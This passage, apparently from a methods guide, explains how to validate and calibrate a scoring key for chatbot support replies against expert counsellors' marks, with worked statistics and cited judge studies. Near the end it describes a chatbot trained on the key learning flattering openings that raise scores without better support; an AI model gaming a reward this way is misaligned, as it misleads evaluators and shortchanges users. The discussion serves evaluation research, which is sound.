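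5. Repeat this for each counsellor, and correct the results for having run several tests.
6. The key passes if it beats at least half of the counsellors.

For example, suppose counsellors A, B and C scored a reply 6, 4 and 5, and its score in the key is 4.6. With A left out, the key's root-mean-square distance from B and C is √((0.6² + 0.4²)/2) = 0.51, and A's is √((2² + 1²)/2) = 1.58, so the key is closer than A to the other two counsellors on this reply.

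The cost allowance reflects the savings from not hiring people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. If there are no ties, an allowance of 0.2 means the key only has to do convincingly better than winning 40% of the replies and losing 60%. Nearly every model they tested passed with an allowance above 0.3 and failed with one below 0.05, so the company should fix the number before it sees any results.

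Suppose the 50 replies come out like this, with an allowance of 0.2:

| Counsellor left out | Key closer | Counsellor closer | Tied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 22 | 2 | 0.025 |
| B | 30 | 17 | 3 | 0.0006 |
| C | 20 | 28 | 2 | 0.39 |

A p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the key if the key were no better than the allowance requires. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, the key beats A and B and passes. But a lucky result is more likely with three tests than with one, so the correction sets stricter limits: 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. Under these limits, the key beats only B, so it fails.

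Calderon and colleagues also average the key's share of wins, counting ties as wins, over the left-out people. The average here is 0.55, so the key was at least as close as a randomly chosen counsellor 55% of the time. The key still failed the test because 50 replies are too few to be sure. Ties make the test more sensitive, but an average such as 4.6 rarely ties with a person's score, whereas a model's whole-number scores often do, so a consensus key may need 100 replies or more.

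### Adapting the test to a consensus key

A consensus key may put the replies in the right order but score them all two points too high, and so lose nearly every comparison. Calderon and colleagues suggest replacing each rater's scores with ranks when only the order matters. The company could test the ranks first, then repeat the test after converting the key to the counsellors' scale.

The cost allowance also needs more thought for novices than for a language model. If novices earn $15 an hour and spend three minutes on each reply, 30 of them cost $22.50 per reply, while one counsellor at Mercor's average rate costs about $4.30. The novices save money only if the company turns their ratings into a rubric that a model can apply to thousands of further replies. Otherwise, the reason for the allowance is that counsellors are hard to find, and 0.1 may be more reasonable than 0.2.

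A more serious problem is that a useless key can do well, such as one that gives every reply the counsellors' overall average score. With a single-counsellor reliability of 0.45, one counsellor's random errors are slightly larger than the real differences between replies. This key would therefore be closer to the other two counsellors than the left-out one is on about 52% of replies. With 100 replies and an allowance of 0.2, it could well pass.

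Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' results for news summaries. The human raters gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, passed for that quality. Across all four qualities, Mistral had the highest average share of wins of the six models, but its correlation with the raters was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass for consistency, and they propose giving more weight to items with rare scores. The company should require a good correlation as well as a pass.

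In *AltRA-Test*, a follow-up to the first test with some of the same researchers, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) check the panel as a whole. They repeatedly draw a new sample of the marked items, take three people's scores for each item and replace one with the model's score. They then calculate Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than 10%. The flat key would fail because replacing a counsellor with it would lower alpha from 0.45 to about 0.23, a fall of about 0.22, and the rule allows a fall of at most 0.055 here.

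In their simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the models that were better than the people and under 5% of those that were worse. Different people can mark different items, as long as each item gets at least three scores. This could help the company more than refining the statistics. Thirty counsellors could each mark 10 replies in half an hour, which would give 100 replies three marks each, and they may be easier to find than three counsellors who can give a whole day.

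If only one counsellor were available, Calderon and colleagues would compare the key with non-experts instead, to see which comes closer to her scores. The company could check whether its key predicts her marks better than a typical counselling student does. The key would easily beat careless students, and Calderon and colleagues admit that their procedure can't fully prevent anyone from choosing poor raters on purpose.

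### Why beating a weak benchmark proves little

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used this kind of benchmark to justify a model judge in *The Alien Space of Science*. They had built a system that proposes research ideas about language models. AI agents developed some of the ideas, ran small experiments and wrote reports, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged which of two reports was better. To check the judge, the researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, with five people for each of the ten pairs.

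The judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of verdicts, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge tracks the experts' consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

Agreement of 58% between experts is a weak benchmark, because coin flips would agree 50% of the time. Suppose each expert has the same probability, *p*, of picking the report that most such experts would prefer. Two experts then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.58 when *p* is 0.70. Even a judge that always picked the preferred report would agree with individual experts only 70% of the time, because each expert would pick the other report 30% of the time. On this model, a judge that agrees with individual experts 68% of the time picks the preferred report about 95% of the time.

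But the 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. At 54%, the judge would have picked the preferred report only 60% of the time, less often than a typical expert. The judge also matched the majority of the five experts on 8 of the 10 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. These results are encouraging but compatible with either a very good judge or a mediocre one. Artiles and colleagues describe their human study as small and call for a larger one.

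When experts agree little with one another, even a poor key can match their level of agreement. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model giving random answers could pass their test when alpha between people was below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. For two equally common verdicts, 58% agreement is about 0.16 after correction for chance, which is under that limit. Likewise, if one counsellor's reliability were 0.20 instead of 0.45, a key that correlated only 0.50 with the expert standard would beat a typical counsellor. The company should therefore publish the counsellors' agreement with one another beside every result for the key.

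Goldfarb and colleagues measure how well experts agree with each other and with the judge on the same scale. They stop working on the judge when it reaches the experts' level or stops improving, which is a sensible rule if the experts agree well. Their summary of the results is harder to use for this comparison because it gives an alpha of 0.72 for the experts and an F1 of 0.86 for the judge. These figures don't show whether the judge agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other.

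### How much 50 replies can establish

A correlation from 50 replies is only an estimate. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty is to transform the correlation *r* so that its sampling error becomes nearly normal:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of replies. For a correlation of 0.80, *z* is 1.10. With 50 replies, the standard error is 0.146, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.81 to 1.38. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.88.

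| Replies marked | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 35 | 0.64 to 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.74 to 0.84 |

A sample of 50 replies can show that a key is much better than useless, but it can't distinguish a fairly good key from an excellent one. If the company requires a correlation of at least 0.75, an observed 0.80 isn't enough to show that the key meets the standard. Correcting for the counsellors' random error raises the estimate and widens its interval, so both limits need the correction too.

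The company can use a bootstrap to find an interval for the difference between the key and a left-out counsellor. It draws 50 replies at random from the 50 marked ones, putting each back before drawing the next, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the difference for that sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Replies to the same message should enter or leave each sample together. Artiles and colleagues similarly resampled whole pairs of reports, because five verdicts on one pair are not independent evidence about the judge.

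Small samples are particularly misleading about rare failures. If only 10 of the marked replies overlook a danger, a key that fails to give a low score to a quarter of such replies would still get all 10 right about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the key misses fewer than 5%, the company would need 59 such replies, and the key would have to get all of them right.

### Separate checks by criterion

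A key can correlate well with the counsellors overall and still fail completely on one criterion. The rubric weights its four criteria 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If, for simplicity, we treat them as unrelated and equally variable, a key that correlates 0.9 with the counsellors on the first three and 0 on the fourth, pointing people to other help, still has an overall correlation of 0.87. The company could not tell from that figure that the key fails on the criterion that matters most when someone is in danger.

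Calderon and colleagues found such differences in expert ratings of AI replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support. Two of the six models passed on the whole set, beating three quarters of the experts. When the researchers tested the ten questions separately, every model passed on sensitivity, but no model passed on four of the others. The models tended to fail on questions that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the person's situation. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but a crowd's key could be uneven in the same way.

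The counsellors therefore have to score each criterion as well as the whole reply, which takes them longer. Calderon and colleagues also advise correcting for the number of tests. Four criteria and three counsellors make 12 tests, so the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.0013. With 50 replies, a good key could easily fail. For most criteria, the company may do better to publish the correlations with their intervals and run the formal test only on the one or two that matter most.

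### Separate checks by type of reply

Suppose the key's scores have a correlation of 0.85 with the counsellors' on 990 of the 1,000 replies. The other 10 are to people who may be in danger, and on these the key typically gives a 6 where the counsellors give a 2. Including them lowers the correlation only to about 0.79, a drop within the margin of error for a sample of 50 replies. A random sample of 50 would contain none of the 10 about 60% of the time.

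Pooling different types of replies can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose half of the replies are about failed exams and half are about bereavement, and both the key and the counsellors score the exam replies three points higher on average. If scores within each type have a standard deviation of 1 and the key's scores are unrelated to the counsellors' within each type, the overall correlation is still 0.69, even though the key would be useless for finding the better of two replies about bereavement.

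Raters' judgments can also differ by group. Omar and colleagues tested models on conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the ratings, but only one of them passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. If the company later recruits counsellors from several schools of counselling, it could run the same check for each school.

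### Separate checks of the ranking of chatbots

A company may care more about which of two chatbots is better than about single replies. Suppose the counsellors would score chatbot B 0.1 points higher than chatbot A on average, but the novices like A's warm openings and add 0.3 points to all its replies. The key then ranks A first, but its correlation with the counsellors' scores over single replies falls only from 0.85 to about 0.84, because 0.3 points is small compared with the differences between replies.

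To look for this kind of favouritism, the company can subtract the counsellors' average score from the key's score for each reply and compare the two chatbots' average gaps. With 25 marked replies from each chatbot, a correlation of 0.85 between the key's and counsellors' scores, and a standard deviation of 1.2 points for both, the difference between the average gaps has a standard error of about 0.19 points. A bias of 0.3 points could therefore go undetected, but a bias of a full point would almost certainly be detected. If the key puts one chatbot only slightly ahead, 50 expert-marked replies are too few to confirm that ranking.

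Random guessing puts three chatbots in the counsellors' order one time in six, so a perfect match is weak evidence that the key ranks chatbots well. Adding more chatbots to the comparison helps only a little.

### Checking against later outcomes

Chehbouni and colleagues point out that agreement with a chosen reference captures only one aspect of validity. Another check is whether the key's scores predict something people care about. This is the only real check when nobody qualifies as an expert.

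For example, in the Army study *Traffic crash involvement*, Legree, Heffner and colleagues tested whether safer drivers judge hazards more accurately. In one test, soldiers said how much a driver should slow down in each of 14 conditions, from 0 to 20 miles per hour. The average answers were 1.5 for clear weather and light traffic, 8.4 for a driver upset with family over money, and 14.8 for snow and heavy traffic. Legree and colleagues used these averages as the key.

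Soldiers whose answers were closer to the key had slightly fewer crashes, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.20. The questions about upset, stressed or ill drivers best predicted crashes in which the soldier was at fault. One of those correlations was −0.20 in a sample of 211, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.33 to −0.07. It is unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in crashes.

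This result shows that closeness to the average answer has some connection with real driving, but not that the averages are the right speeds. If most people underestimate how much to slow down when upset, the key does too, and a driver who knows better loses points. Scores could still predict crashes if large departures from the average mostly came from careless people. Careful people may also answer sensibly and drive safely, whether or not they know more about hazards. The study had no expert key, so it can't show whether experts' answers would have predicted crashes better.

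The company needs slightly different evidence, because it scores replies and not people. It could ask people a day after a conversation whether it helped, then check whether those who received higher-scoring replies were more likely to say yes. If the true correlation is 0.15, the company would need about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Some troubles are easier to answer well and also easier to get over, so higher-scoring replies could be followed by better outcomes even if the replies made no difference. To rule this out, the company could write two acceptable replies to the same message, one with a higher score than the other, and choose at random which to send. It should leave anyone who may be in danger out of this test. It should also choose the outcome carefully, because a person who comes back to the chatbot the next day may have found it helpful, or may still be just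 as unhappy and have nobody else to talk to.

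## Putting the key on the experts' scale

A key that ranks replies well may still be on a different scale from the counsellors' ratings. If so, the fourth premise of the argument for a consensus key fails, and the company can't yet use the counsellors' pass mark or report how supportive its chatbot is on average. Calibrating the key to the counsellors' scale can often fix this.

### Faults that a correlation hides

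Suppose the counsellors would score four replies 1, 4, 5 and 6, and their cut score, the lowest score that passes, is 5. Here are three faulty keys:

| Reply | Counsellors | Generous key | Bunched key | Uneven key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Replies that pass | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

All three keys put the replies in the counsellors' order. The correlation with the counsellors' scores is 1 for the generous and bunched keys and 0.86 for the uneven key. The generous key is at the wrong level, as the crowd's ratings of empathy mostly were. The bunched key has the wrong slope, because its scores rise by half a point for each one-point rise in the counsellors' scores. The weakest cadets showed a more severe form of this problem. The uneven key has the right average and spread, but it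 scores the two middling replies too low, so 5 is the wrong cut score for it.

These faults can be large when language models act as judges. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge setups with 4,501 ratings that US workers gave to AI responses to tasks from occupations they knew. On the nine-point scale, a 7 meant the response was just good enough to use without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges accepted from 3.0% to 97.9%. Yet 25 of the 33 judges scored at least 60% at ordering pairs of responses as the workers did, where guessing would score 50%.

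One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave scores that averaged only 0.12 points higher than the workers' but accepted 78.4% of the responses, because many of its scores were near the cut score. Ranking ability was also a poor guide to which judge had the right acceptance rate. When Lyu and Thompson chose a judge for its ranking ability on half of the tasks, its acceptance rate on the other half was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 5.8 when they chose it for its acceptance rate.

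Only one worker rated each response, so some disagreements over individual responses are probably the worker's error. But random errors can't explain why the strictest judge, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 3.2 points below the workers.

### Fitting a line

The simplest correction is to subtract the average gap between the key's scores and the experts' scores, which fixes the generous key. Fitting a line from the key's scores to the experts' scores also corrects the slope. For the bunched key, doubling each score and subtracting 4 recovers the counsellors' scores exactly.

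Real scores don't fall on a line. Suppose the key averages 5.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2, while the average of the three counsellors' marks has a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Suppose also that the two correlate 0.67, as they would if the key correlated 0.80 with the expert standard. The line that best predicts the counsellors' marks has a slope of 0.67 × 1.4/1.2 = 0.78:

converted score = 4.2 + 0.78 × (key's score − 5.1)

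A 6 from the key becomes a 4.9 on the experts' scale. With 15 marked replies, the 95% interval for the slope would run from about 0.3 to 1.3. Estimating the slope would add about as much error as correcting it removes, so the company should correct only the level. With 50 marked replies, the interval would narrow to between 0.5 and 1.0, and the line would be worth fitting.

The company had set aside 35 of its 50 marked replies for testing. Fitting the line to them doesn't affect the test of ranking, because a rising line leaves the correlation unchanged, but it would spoil a test of the converted scores. To avoid this, the company can divide the 50 replies into five groups, fit the line to four of them, and use it to convert the scores in the fifth. It can then repeat this for each group, so that every reply's converted score comes from a line fitted without it.

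A best-predicting line pulls uncertain scores towards the average, so the converted scores have a standard deviation of only 0.67 × 1.4 = 0.94. If the scores follow a bell curve, the counsellors would pass 28% of replies at a cut score of 5, but the converted key would pass only 20%.

The company could instead give the line a slope of 1.4/1.2 = 1.17, so that the converted scores have the same spread as the counsellors' scores and the right share of replies passes. A 6 from the key then becomes a 5.25 and passes. The typical error on a single reply rises from 1.04 to 1.14 points. The matched line is therefore better than the best-predicting line for estimating how many replies would pass, but worse for estimating one reply's score.

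### Curves that may only rise

Correcting the uneven key requires a curve rather than a straight line. Isotonic regression finds the curve that comes closest to the experts' scores without ever falling. Suppose the key gives equal numbers of replies a 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the counsellors' average marks for those groups are 2.8, 4.4, 4.0 and 5.6. Because the average drops from 4.4 to 4.0, the method merges those two groups and gives both their joint average, 4.2. It continues merging groups until no drops remain.

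Isotonic regression can create ties by merging different scores. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) calibrated small models' stated confidence. Isotonic regression merged an average of 20.2 confidence levels into 5.3, and sometimes into one. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, kept every level. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), isotonic regression memorised its calibration data when the scores took few distinct values. When there is enough calibration data, the paper recommends beta calibration, which fits a more flexible smooth curve, with a penalty against overfitting. Otherwise, it recommends Platt scaling.

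The evidence is mixed on how many expert marks are needed to fit a curve. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), the raw scores had an average error of 0.454. With 50 marks, isotonic regression gave 0.461 and a two-parameter curve gave 0.457, so neither helped. With 100 marks, the errors fell to 0.445 and 0.450. These differences are small compared with the variation between random samples. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 examples helped substantially when calibrating models' confidence in their answers to maths problems, but that some datasets needed more for a stable improvement.

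Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets, all with five-point scales. For methods that learn from one mark at a time, they also tested rules for when to stop collecting marks. Stopping after 100 marks typically left the error about 9% above the lowest reached in the same run, and stopping after 200 left it 5–6% above. Rules for detecting when the error had levelled off did worse. So with 50 marks, the company should probably use a line, and consider a curve once it has 100 to 200.

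Quantile matching ranked first in their comparison. If 80% of the key's scores are at or below 6, and 80% of the counsellors' scores are at or below 5, a 6 in the key becomes a 5. The method lowered the typical error by 31%, to 0.53 points. All the methods performed poorly on a dataset whose criteria changed from item to item, which is a reason to calibrate each criterion in a rubric separately.

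No method can move scores past the ends of the scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 expert-panel scores to calibrate a jury of language models that was about one point too strict on a five-point scale. Isotonic regression removed the gap but compressed the scores near the top, since 5 was still the maximum. Correcting novices who are too generous would compress scores near the bottom instead.

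### Choosing the cut score directly

Calibrating the average doesn't guarantee the right acceptance rate. Isotonic regression brought the averages of nearly all of Lyu and Thompson's judges within 0.003 points of the workers' average, but their acceptance rates were still typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance itself reduced this error to at most 0.1 percentage points. A constant that ignored the judge did the same, which shows that a key can have the right acceptance rate without accepting the right replies.

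If the company mainly needs a pass mark, it can leave the key's scores alone and look for the cut score that best reproduces the counsellors' decisions. Suppose the 50 marked replies come out like this:

| Key's score | Replies | Replies the counsellors pass |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.5 | 15 | 1 |
| 4.5 to 5.4 | 16 | 3 |
| 5.5 to 6.4 | 13 | 6 |
| 6.5 or more | 6 | 4 |

A cut score of 5.5 would wrongly pass 9 replies and wrongly fail 4, while 6.5 would wrongly pass 2 and wrongly fail 10. The totals, 13 and 12, are nearly equal, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. If passing a poor reply does three times as much harm as failing a good one, 6.5 is clearly better. But the counsellors passed only 14 replies, so a few different marks could change the answer.

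### Rasch models for strict and lenient raters

The repairs so far treat the key as a single rater. If different novices rated different replies, a reply's score also depends on who rated it. A many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separates these influences:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = quality of the reply − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for a score of *k*

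*P*ₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of *k*. The right-hand side is in logits, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of a *k* rather than a *k* − 1 by *e*, or about 2.7. Suppose a reply has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold for a 6 is 0.5. For a lenient novice with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so a 6 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 5. For a strict novice with a severity of 0.5, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely. Software estimates the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds together from the ratings.

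The model can place one group of raters on another group's scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. They estimated the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties from those ratings, fixed those values, and then estimated how severe each of nine language models was. The language models differed systematically from people in severity.

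A separate analysis of the models' ratings found faults that agreement statistics miss. The models agreed well on a question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but the thresholds between its response levels were out of order, so the levels didn't work as a scale.

The company should likewise fix the scale using the counsellors' marks. If it puts 30 novices and three counsellors into one analysis, the novices' ratings will largely determine the estimates of quality, and their shared errors will count as quality. A single severity figure also can't correct the scores of a rater who bunches them in the middle.

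According to *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994), 50 observations are enough to place an item or a person within one logit with 99% confidence, and about 150 are enough to place them within half a logit. Each score level also needs at least 10 observations. A counsellor who marks 50 replies can't supply 10 for each of seven levels. Three counsellors would supply 150 marks, which may be enough if the model uses the same thresholds for all three, though 1s and 7s could still be too rare.

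The raters also need to have some replies in common, or the model can't separate a rater's strictness from the quality of the replies they received. Winsteps' *Missing and sparse data considerations*, a help page for Rasch software, quotes a simulation in which reducing the overlap harmed the estimates for raters more than those for the people they rated. Having every novice and counsellor rate the same 50 replies would link the two groups' ratings well.

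### Correcting an average with a few expert marks

Often the company only wants to know how supportive the chatbot is on average. Prediction-powered inference estimates this without converting individual scores to the experts' scale. It takes the key's average score over all the replies and corrects it by the average gap between the experts' scores and the key's on the replies the experts marked.

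Say that the key averages 5.1 on the 1,000 replies. On a random 50 of them, the counsellors score 0.9 lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The corrected average is 5.1 − 0.9 = 4.2. Its 95% margin of error has two sources, the key's average over 1,000 replies and the correction from 50:

1.96 × √(1.2²/1,000 + 0.8²/50) = 0.23

With the counsellors' 50 marks alone, the margin would be 1.96 × 1.4/√50 = 0.39. The counsellors would have to mark about 140 replies to reach 0.23 without the key. The key already accounts for much of the variation between replies, so the marks are needed only to estimate the differences between the key's scores and the counsellors'.

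This example is optimistic. A standard deviation of 0.8 for the differences implies that the key correlates 0.82 with the average of the counsellors' marks, when even a perfect key would reach only 0.84 because of the noise in three counsellors' marks. The margin grows as the correlation falls:

| Correlation between key and counsellors | Margin with the full correction | Margin with the best weight on the key |
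|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Below a correlation of about 0.45, the full correction is worse than ignoring the key, because the key adds more noise than it removes. The last column uses a refinement that gives the key less weight when it predicts the counsellors poorly:

estimate = counsellors' average on the 50 + λ × (key's average on the 1,000 − key's average on the 50)

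If λ is 1, this is almost the same as the full correction, and if λ is 0, the key has no influence. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives the best λ and a rule of thumb for how much the key reduces the number of expert marks needed. When the key covers many more replies than the experts mark, the reduction is roughly the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.67 saves about 45% of the marks.

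But the company has to estimate λ from the same few marks. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for scores that follow a bell curve, the refinement beats expert marks alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of marked items. That threshold is 0.14 for 50 replies and 0.35 for 10. With 50 marks, even a useless key would widen the margin by only about 1%. Mani and colleagues also warn that using the same marks to choose λ and to calculate the margin tends to understate the margin.

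The marked replies have to be a random sample, or the company has to weight them to represent the whole set. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods also assume nobody used earlier marks to choose which replies to mark next.

### How much this has saved in AI evaluation

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to comparisons between translation systems, using six datasets from an annual competition. For each passage, it takes the difference between two systems' human scores and the difference between the same systems' automatic scores. The share of human marks saved is about the squared correlation between those differences. Even an automatic score that correlates negatively with people's scores can save marks, because λ can be negative.

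The key's correlation with the counsellors' scores for single replies may mislead a company that compares two chatbots. Some messages are easier to answer well than others, which can raise this correlation, but the effect cancels when both chatbots answer the same message. If the differences between the chatbots' scores from the key correlate only 0.5 with the differences from the counsellors, the key saves 25% of the marks, even if its scores for single replies correlate 0.67 with theirs.

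Other savings have been small. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots, and the model's choices matched people's 68.34% of the time. If we ignore ties and treat the two answers as equally common, this match rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which would save only about 13% of the human judgements. The paper's remedy keeps the model's judgement only where a second program predicts that GPT-5.2 will agree with people.

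Lyu and Thompson found almost no saving. Their judges' calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings, so even the ideal weight could narrow the margin by only about 4%. Each response had only one rating, so much of the remaining variance was probably the workers' random error. Averaging several counsellors' marks for each reply would reduce this kind of error. A good key would then explain more of the variance and cut the number of marked replies needed by a larger share, though each reply would cost more to mark.

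### What calibration cannot repair

Suppose the key gives a 6 to a soothing reply that misses a hint of self-harm and a 5.5 to a reply that asks about the hint, while the counsellors give them a 2 and a 6. A linear conversion with a positive slope still scores the dangerous reply higher. Isotonic regression can at best tie them, giving both a 4. No conversion that uses only the key's score can put them in the right order, because it treats a 6 for good support the same as a 6 for a warm tone.

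Subasic and colleagues' results agree with this. The median rank correlation between the judges and people was 0.494 both before and after calibration, although most of the methods brought the scores significantly closer to people's. Novices' shared errors therefore limit how good a key can be, and calibration can't raise that limit.

The company can change the order only by adding information. If it knows that novices over-reward warm openings, it can include whether a reply has one as a second variable when predicting the counsellors' marks. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) did this with response length, which judges often reward for its own sake, and ranked AI systems more accurately. But 50 marks are enough to estimate only one or two such corrections. If half the marked replies have a warm opening, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.3 points,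 so the company could easily fail to distinguish a true effect of half a point from zero.

### When a calibration expires

A calibration measures how the key's scores differed from the counsellors' on one set of replies. Even if people send the same messages, a new model may write longer or warmer replies, and a key that scored the old replies 0.9 points too high may score the new ones 1.5 points too high.

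Landesberg and Narayan propose checking a calibration against fresh expert marks for each new system. If the average gap between the experts' marks and the converted scores is close to zero, the company can keep the calibration. Otherwise, it should recalibrate or stop reporting absolute scores for that system. They tested the check on 4,961 prompts and five versions of an AI system. A calibration from the base version passed for a near copy, a premium version and one with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful version, whose converted scores were 0.31 too high, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

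The test shows that a fresh sample can catch a large failure. It is less informative about ordinary changes between models, which are rarely as extreme as making a chatbot deliberately unhelpful. The study also used GPT-5 as the expert, so it doesn't show how well the calibrations would have held against human judgement.

Training a model to score well on the key is riskier than replacing the model, because training reinforces whatever the key rewards. Suppose a warm opening adds 0.5 points to novices' ratings and nothing to counsellors', and 30% of the chatbot's replies have one. If the chatbot learns to open every reply this way, the key's average rises by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points with no gain in support. The key's correlation with the counsellors may improve, because the opening no longer makes one reply score higher than another, so a company that checked only the correlation could conclude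 that the key was working better.

Landesberg and Narayan describe a similar danger with replies that begin "You're absolutely right!", which can score well on inexpensive measures but have little value to users. But their unhelpful version only roughly represents this problem, because it wasn't trained to please the judge. It is therefore uncertain how quickly training would make a key built from novices' ratings unreliable.

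### Scheduling fresh expert checks

The number of fresh marks determines how large an error the company can find. With the line fitted earlier, the counsellors' marks typically differ from the converted scores by 1.04 points, which gives these figures:

| Fresh replies marked | Average error the check would detect four times in five |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.29 |

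The warm openings would raise the converted average by 0.78 × 0.35 = 0.27 points, which a check of 50 replies would miss more often than not. The company could catch such a change sooner by tracking features that can be measured without the experts, such as reply length and how replies open, and calling in the counsellors when one of these changes suddenly.

A check of 50 replies takes each counsellor two and a half hours at three minutes a reply. It makes sense to run one before each new chatbot goes into use, and again whenever the company changes the rubric or the language model that applies it. During training on the key, regular checks of 20 replies would show whether the counsellors' marks are rising with the key's scores. If the key's scores keep rising after the counsellors' marks have levelled off, the company should stop training on that key.

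Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their test prompts fixed, to compare results over time, and refresh the rest. They keep the prompts private so that developers can't tune their models to them. The company could similarly reuse about 32 of its 50 messages each time, have the new chatbot answer them, and keep all 50 out of its training data. It could also add 10 old replies for the counsellors to mark again, since a gap may come from a change in their standards rather than in the chatbot.

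Chehbouni and colleagues ask anyone running a changing evaluation to say in advance how they will maintain or retire it. For example, the company could plan to refit the line when a check finds an average error above half a point. If the correlation with the counsellors' ratings has also fallen, it could plan to collect new novice ratings, because refitting the line wouldn't restore the ranking.
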